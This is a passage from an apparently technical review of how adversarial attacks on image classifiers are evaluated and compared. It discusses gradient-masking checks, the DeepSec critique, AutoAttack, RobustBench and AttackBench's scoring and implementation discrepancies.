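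*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct the image. A 400-pass attack with a large budget defeated all of them except Hyperprior, and *Keep It Real* attributes this exception to masking. It also treats a defence's failure at a large budget as evidence that its robustness at smaller budgets is probably real. That inference is weaker, because an attack can find useful gradients far from the image and still miss adversarial examples close to it.

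Another test compares the calculated gradient with measured changes in the loss. *DRIFT* (2025) does this for a defended vision transformer on ImageNet, using ten random directions per image. It finds differences between about 0.001 and 0.01 and concludes that the gradients are informative. But unless these differences are relative errors, they are about as large as the slopes being checked. The median gradient has a length of 1.67, so in 150,528 dimensions the loss typically has a slope of about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004, along a random direction.

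*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) tracks the cosine similarity between successive gradients and the length of each gradient during an attack. These measurements can distinguish a gradient that keeps changing direction from one that is only small. Averaging gradients may help when the direction is unstable, while a different loss or a normalised step may be enough when the gradient is small.

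## How can attack methods be compared fairly?

Errors in an attack's code or settings can change a model's measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points, as the corrected evaluations from 2022 and earlier showed. A comparison of two attacks may therefore measure how carefully someone implemented and tuned each one. Benchmarks are designed to remove these differences by running every attack under the same conditions.

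### Why published comparisons mislead

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones. Cinà and colleagues object that these papers use different models, metrics, code and amounts of computation.

The choice of metric alone can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose attack A needs perturbations of 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.30 to fool a model on four images, while attack B needs 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. At a budget of 0.05, A fools the model on half the images and B on none. At 0.10, B succeeds on all four, while A still succeeds on only half. B also has the smaller median perturbation (0.075 against 0.115).

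Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can use different amounts of computation. A simple attack makes one forward and one backward pass through the model per iteration, but others restart several times or, like the Carlini–Wagner attack, tune a setting as they run.

Another problem is that researchers often test new attacks only on TRADES and the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the two best attacks then on record differed by 0.03 percentage points in robust accuracy. Because attacks have been tested so often on the same few networks, some may work well only on those.

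### DeepSec and its critique

The DeepSec platform (Ling et al., 2019) was an early attempt at a uniform comparison. It covered 16 attacks and 13 defences. Carlini (2019) argued in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* that DeepSec's results were misleading.

DeepSec's most serious flaw was that it built the adversarial examples on an undefended model and then replayed them on the defended ones. This measures how well the examples transfer between models, but DeepSec presented the results as those of full-access attacks. A defence can do well on this test and still fail against an attacker who uses the defended model's gradients.

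DeepSec also averaged over attacks. If a defence always stops nine attacks and never stops a tenth, its average robustness is 90%, but an attacker would use the tenth. The averages also combined attacks that used different norms. According to Carlini, a score of 60% meant that an attacker who picks an l∞ attack half the time, an l2 attack 45% of the time and an l0 attack otherwise would fail 60% of the time.

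Some of the attack code was faulty as well. The table gives success rates on MNIST:

| Attack | DeepSec | Carlini's comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | his own code on DeepSec's model |
| Jacobian saliency map attack | 76% | 95% | CleverHans |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | earlier paper |
| Projected gradient descent, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | earlier paper |

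The last two comparisons are weaker because the earlier paper used its own models. Chance cannot explain the gap for the sign method. Carlini ran DeepSec's code 16 times and measured a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations away. With that much variation, many of the smaller differences in DeepSec's tables, which have no error bars, could be noise.

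DeepSec compared two attacks on an adversarially trained model using different sets of images. It tested only the examples that had already fooled the undefended model, which left 134 for a single-step attack that targets the least likely class and all 1,000 for the iterative version. DeepSec reported a success rate of 39% for the single-step attack and 16.3% for the iterative one, although the single-step attack had fooled the defended model only about 52 times and the iterative attack about 163 times.

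DeepSec also reported that on MNIST, an attacker with an l∞ budget of 0.6 did worse than one with 0.2, which is a known warning sign of a failing attack. Carlini examined four attacks and one defence in DeepSec and found a significant flaw in each. He recommended that anyone who rewrites an attack compare the result with existing code.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack avoids averages by combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on images 1 and 2 out of four, and another on images 2 and 3. Each leaves a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they leave 25%. The gain is largest when the attacks fail on different images, so Croce and Hein, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, chose four that work in different ways:

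| Attack | What it does | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | raises the loss within the budget | one run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD, targeted logit ratio | aims at nine wrong classes in turn | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the smallest perturbation towards each of nine wrong classes | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | searches at random, using only the model's scores | one run of 5,000 queries |

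The attacks run in this order, and each one receives only the images that the previous attacks failed to fool the model with. The user sets no step sizes or other parameters. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested the ensemble on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

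RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the perturbation budgets at 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 in l∞ for ImageNet. By 2021 it held more than 120 evaluations. Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model on which standard attacks are unreliable: those whose input gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction. This rules out many defences whose evaluation needs BPDA or averaging over random draws, so the leaderboard omits the cases where the choice of attack matters most.

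AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a permitted model. Xiao and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% for one defence, probably k-winners-take-all. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and more than ten points of that reduction came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Such a large drop from a gradient-free attack is one of the warning signs of gradient masking, so Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 restarts and reached 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

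The leaderboard also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, adding the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.06 points. This suggests AutoAttack was close to the best known attacks on those models, but MultiTargeted resembles the targeted runs already in AutoAttack, so it was not a very independent check.

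*VanillaBench* (July 2026) still describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, with AutoAttack as its evaluation method. Croce and colleagues had planned to replace AutoAttack if a standard attack using similar compute consistently beat it. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary, undefended models for comparison, which RobustBench lacks.

RobustBench compares models using a fixed attack. A benchmark for comparing attacks has to keep the models fixed and control how much computation each attack uses.

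### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes separately for every image. Each attack may use up to 2,000 passes in total, enough for 1,000 ordinary iterations. After that, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but makes no further progress.

The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation the attack produces at any step, so an implementation that returns only its last point is still scored on its best one. This makes the comparison of search methods fairer, but it hides a fault that would affect anyone who used the same code without the wrapper.

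AttackBench measures distances, so it runs each fixed-budget attack at up to ten perturbation budgets in a bisection search. The search first doubles the budget after each failure or halves it after each success, until one run has failed and another has succeeded. If an image needs an l∞ perturbation of 6/255 and the search starts at 1/255, the first success comes at 8/255, and six bisections then narrow the range to 1/16 of a brightness level. Each of the ten runs gets about 100 iterations, while a minimum-norm attack can use all 1,000 in a single run.

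The distances give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, and a stronger attack produces a lower curve with a smaller area beneath it. AttackBench also builds a reference curve by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in the benchmark found. The score of an attack on one model, called local optimality, is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, and A and A* are the areas under the attack's curve and the reference curve up to ε₀. With an accuracy of 0.9, a range of 0.5 and areas of 0.20 and 0.15, the score is

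(0.45 − 0.20) / (0.45 − 0.15) = 0.25 / 0.30 = 0.83

On each model, an attack scores 1 if it matches the reference on every image and 0 if it finds nothing within the range. Global optimality is the average of these scores over all models.

Dividing the area by the model's accuracy gives the average distance over the correctly classified images, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. In the example, the average perturbation is 0.222 for the attack and 0.167 for the reference. The attack's perturbations are therefore a third larger on average than the best known ones, which is not obvious from a score of 0.83.

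The most robust image alone determines ε₀, which affects every score. If one unusually robust image extended the range to 1.0 and left both areas almost unchanged, the same attack would score (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.93. Attacks can therefore score near 1 despite noticeable differences in distance, and a one-point difference in score may reflect a larger difference in distance on one model than on another.

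### The leading attacks

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the original authors' code. They ran them against five CIFAR-10 models, using the whole test set, and four ImageNet models, using 5,000 images. The CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network (C1), a network trained for certified robustness (C2), two adversarially trained networks (C3 and C5) and a k-winners-take-all network (C4). The ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

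The table shows the two highest global scores for each norm, with the runtime in seconds in brackets. "Targeted Auto-PGD" aims at several wrong classes in turn, as MultiTargeted does.

| Norm | CIFAR-10, first | CIFAR-10, second | ImageNet, first | ImageNet, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | σ-zero, 98.4% (292) | FMN, 85.3% (279) | σ-zero, 99.8% (345) | FMN, 87.5% (359) |
| l1 | PDPGD, 93.2% (280) | Auto-PGD for l1, 90.9% (892) | Auto-PGD, 98.0% (1,086) | PDPGD, 97.3% (339) |
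| l2 | DDN, 92.9% (278) | Auto-PGD, 92.9% (709) | DDN, 98.6% (336) | Targeted Auto-PGD, 98.1% (325) |
| l∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% (626) | Auto-PGD, 97.5% (712) | Targeted Auto-PGD, 99.2% (359) | PDPGD, 98.2% (409) |

l0 is the only norm under which one attack is far ahead. The differences under l∞ are tiny, and the tables don't show variation between runs, so the order there means little. Auto-PGD does well even though it was designed for fixed budgets, which supports the idea of turning a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by searching over budgets.

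DDN and Auto-PGD have the same l2 average on CIFAR-10, but DDN is stronger on the certified network (88.7% versus 81.1%) and Auto-PGD is stronger on k-winners-take-all (92.8% versus 83.2%).

A poor result on one model can greatly lower an attack's average score, as it does for FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack. In its best implementation, FAB scores between 86.1% and 97.4% on four of the five CIFAR-10 models under l2, but only 1.2% on k-winners-take-all, where it needs very large perturbations. This lowers its average to about 75% and keeps it out of the top five l2 attacks. Without that model, its average would be 94.0%, second only to DDN and ahead of Auto-PGD. An evaluator whose models have usable gradients might prefer FAB to attacks that rank above it.

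The runtimes are easy to misread too. For CIFAR-10, the summary table gives the number of passes averaged over the five models, but its runtimes match the slowest model's. DDN took 278 seconds on that model and less than four on the certified network. These runtimes appear to be for one batch of 128 images, since the benchmark's hardware could not have processed the whole test set so quickly.

### One attack, several scores

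Implementations of the same attack sometimes differ more than different attacks do. Under l1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD scores 90.9% and the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) 25.6%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the drop to ART's default of five random starts at each budget, compared with one in the original. If every start ran to the end, the 2,000 passes would be enough for only two of the ten budgets, so the search would stop before trying smaller ones.

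This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. ART uses the same five starts under the other norms, where the gap is much smaller. It scores 77.5% under l∞, compared with 97.5% for the original, and its five l2 scores average 71.5%, compared with 92.9%. The restarts may therefore explain a drop of about 20 points, but the l1 drop is 65 points. The comparison may also involve two different algorithms, because the original l1 attack is a variant that its designers adapted to that norm, while the tables list ART's version as ordinary Auto-PGD.

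In a second case, on ImageNet, the text of the AttackBench paper reports that the original Auto-PGD scores 36.2% under l2 and 39.1% under l∞, while the version in AdvLib, a library by two of the paper's authors, scores 95.9% and 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy, and AdvLib uses the logit ratio by default.

The different losses alone are unlikely to explain a 60-point gap, because DDN and the basic iterative method also use cross-entropy and score 98.6% and 97.3% on the same ImageNet models under l2. On CIFAR-10 under l2, the original Auto-PGD averages 92.9%, slightly ahead of AdvLib's version at 90.8%. Settling the question would require running both versions with both losses. The summary table is also confusing because it lists the two implementations together under l2, as if both had scored about 95.9%.

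Speed also depends on the code. On the adversarially trained network C5, the original Auto-PGD took 709 seconds under l2, while AdvLib's version took 277, even though it made slightly more passes. This is probably because, after a few runs of the search over budgets, the images in a batch need different budgets, and AdvLib is the only library tested that can handle them together. When Cinà and colleagues processed one image at a time, the five leading l∞ attacks all took between 8.8 and 12.4 seconds. Auto-PGD's long runtimes in the main table therefore come mostly from its original code.

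Batching also seems to break the Auto-PGD implementation in TorchAttacks, another library. In the main experiments, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, and the attack made no progress. With one image at a time, its l∞ results were similar to those of the original. The fault could be in the library or in how the benchmark calls it.

Some programs crashed. The original code for the Brendel–Bethge attack stops if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's version of FMN fails in the l0 projection. Researchers who compared a new attack with one of these implementations could easily underestimate the older method.

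### How far to trust the ranking

The reference curve is only as good as the attacks that contribute to it. In the worked example, a new attack that lowered the reference area from 0.15 to 0.10 would reduce the old attack's score from 0.83 to 0.71, assuming the range stayed the same. If all the attacks failed in the same way, the best of them would still score close to 1.

This is a concern for k-winners-take-all. AttackBench includes only gradient-based attacks and leaves gradient-free ones to future work. If the model flagged on RobustBench is this defence, a random search found many adversarial examples for it that gradient attacks had missed. The true minimum distances could then be well below the reference, and the high scores on this model would overstate how good the leading attacks are.

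Some published scores also contradict the formula. The TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD that made no progress should have a local optimality of zero, but it scores 66.0% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network. Its l∞ success rate there is 5.2%, which is the model's ordinary error rate. The fast gradient sign method fooled the same network on 99.8% of images but scores 56.2%. The code may handle failed images differently from the paper's formula. The leading attacks succeed on nearly all images, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on their scores, but low and middling scores are unreliable unless read with the success rate.

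The summary table contains at least one copying error. Its fifth-place entry for l1 on CIFAR-10 is labelled EAD, a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the listed score (70%), number of forward passes (923) and runtime match the detailed results for a different attack, ALMA. EAD's own scores average 72%, which still places it fifth.

Cinà and colleagues report a total of 815 experiments, but the combinations of implementations and models add up to only 650. The 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models make 510, and the 35 implementations on four ImageNet models make 140. The version published at AAAI, an AI conference, in 2025 repeats the figure of 815 and does not explain the other 165.

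AttackBench tests only untargeted attacks with default settings. Defaults show what a typical user would get, but they penalise a good method if its library sets a poor default, as the ART case suggests. Using defaults also makes the limit of 2,000 passes important. This limit corresponds to the 1,000 iterations used in several earlier papers, including those on DDN and FMN, so these attacks ran under conditions close to their original tests. Members of the AttackBench team also developed DDN, FMN and σ-zero. The code and results are public, so others can check the ranking, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence.

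According to Cinà and colleagues, nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient or use the best linear step for the norm, and none has a fixed step size. These are correlations among attacks that differ in many other ways. The basic iterative method has no step schedule, yet on ImageNet it scores 98.0% under l∞, only 1.2 points behind the leader. Cinà and colleagues also note that momentum and Adam are uncommon among the best attacks, but Auto-PGD, which uses momentum, ranks first or second under three of the four norms on CIFAR-10.

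Finding out which parts of an attack matter would require changing one part while keeping the rest the same. Croce and Hein did this when they compared Auto-PGD's step rule with fixed steps. AttackBench's wrapper could measure such variants under equal computation, but its published results compare only complete attacks.
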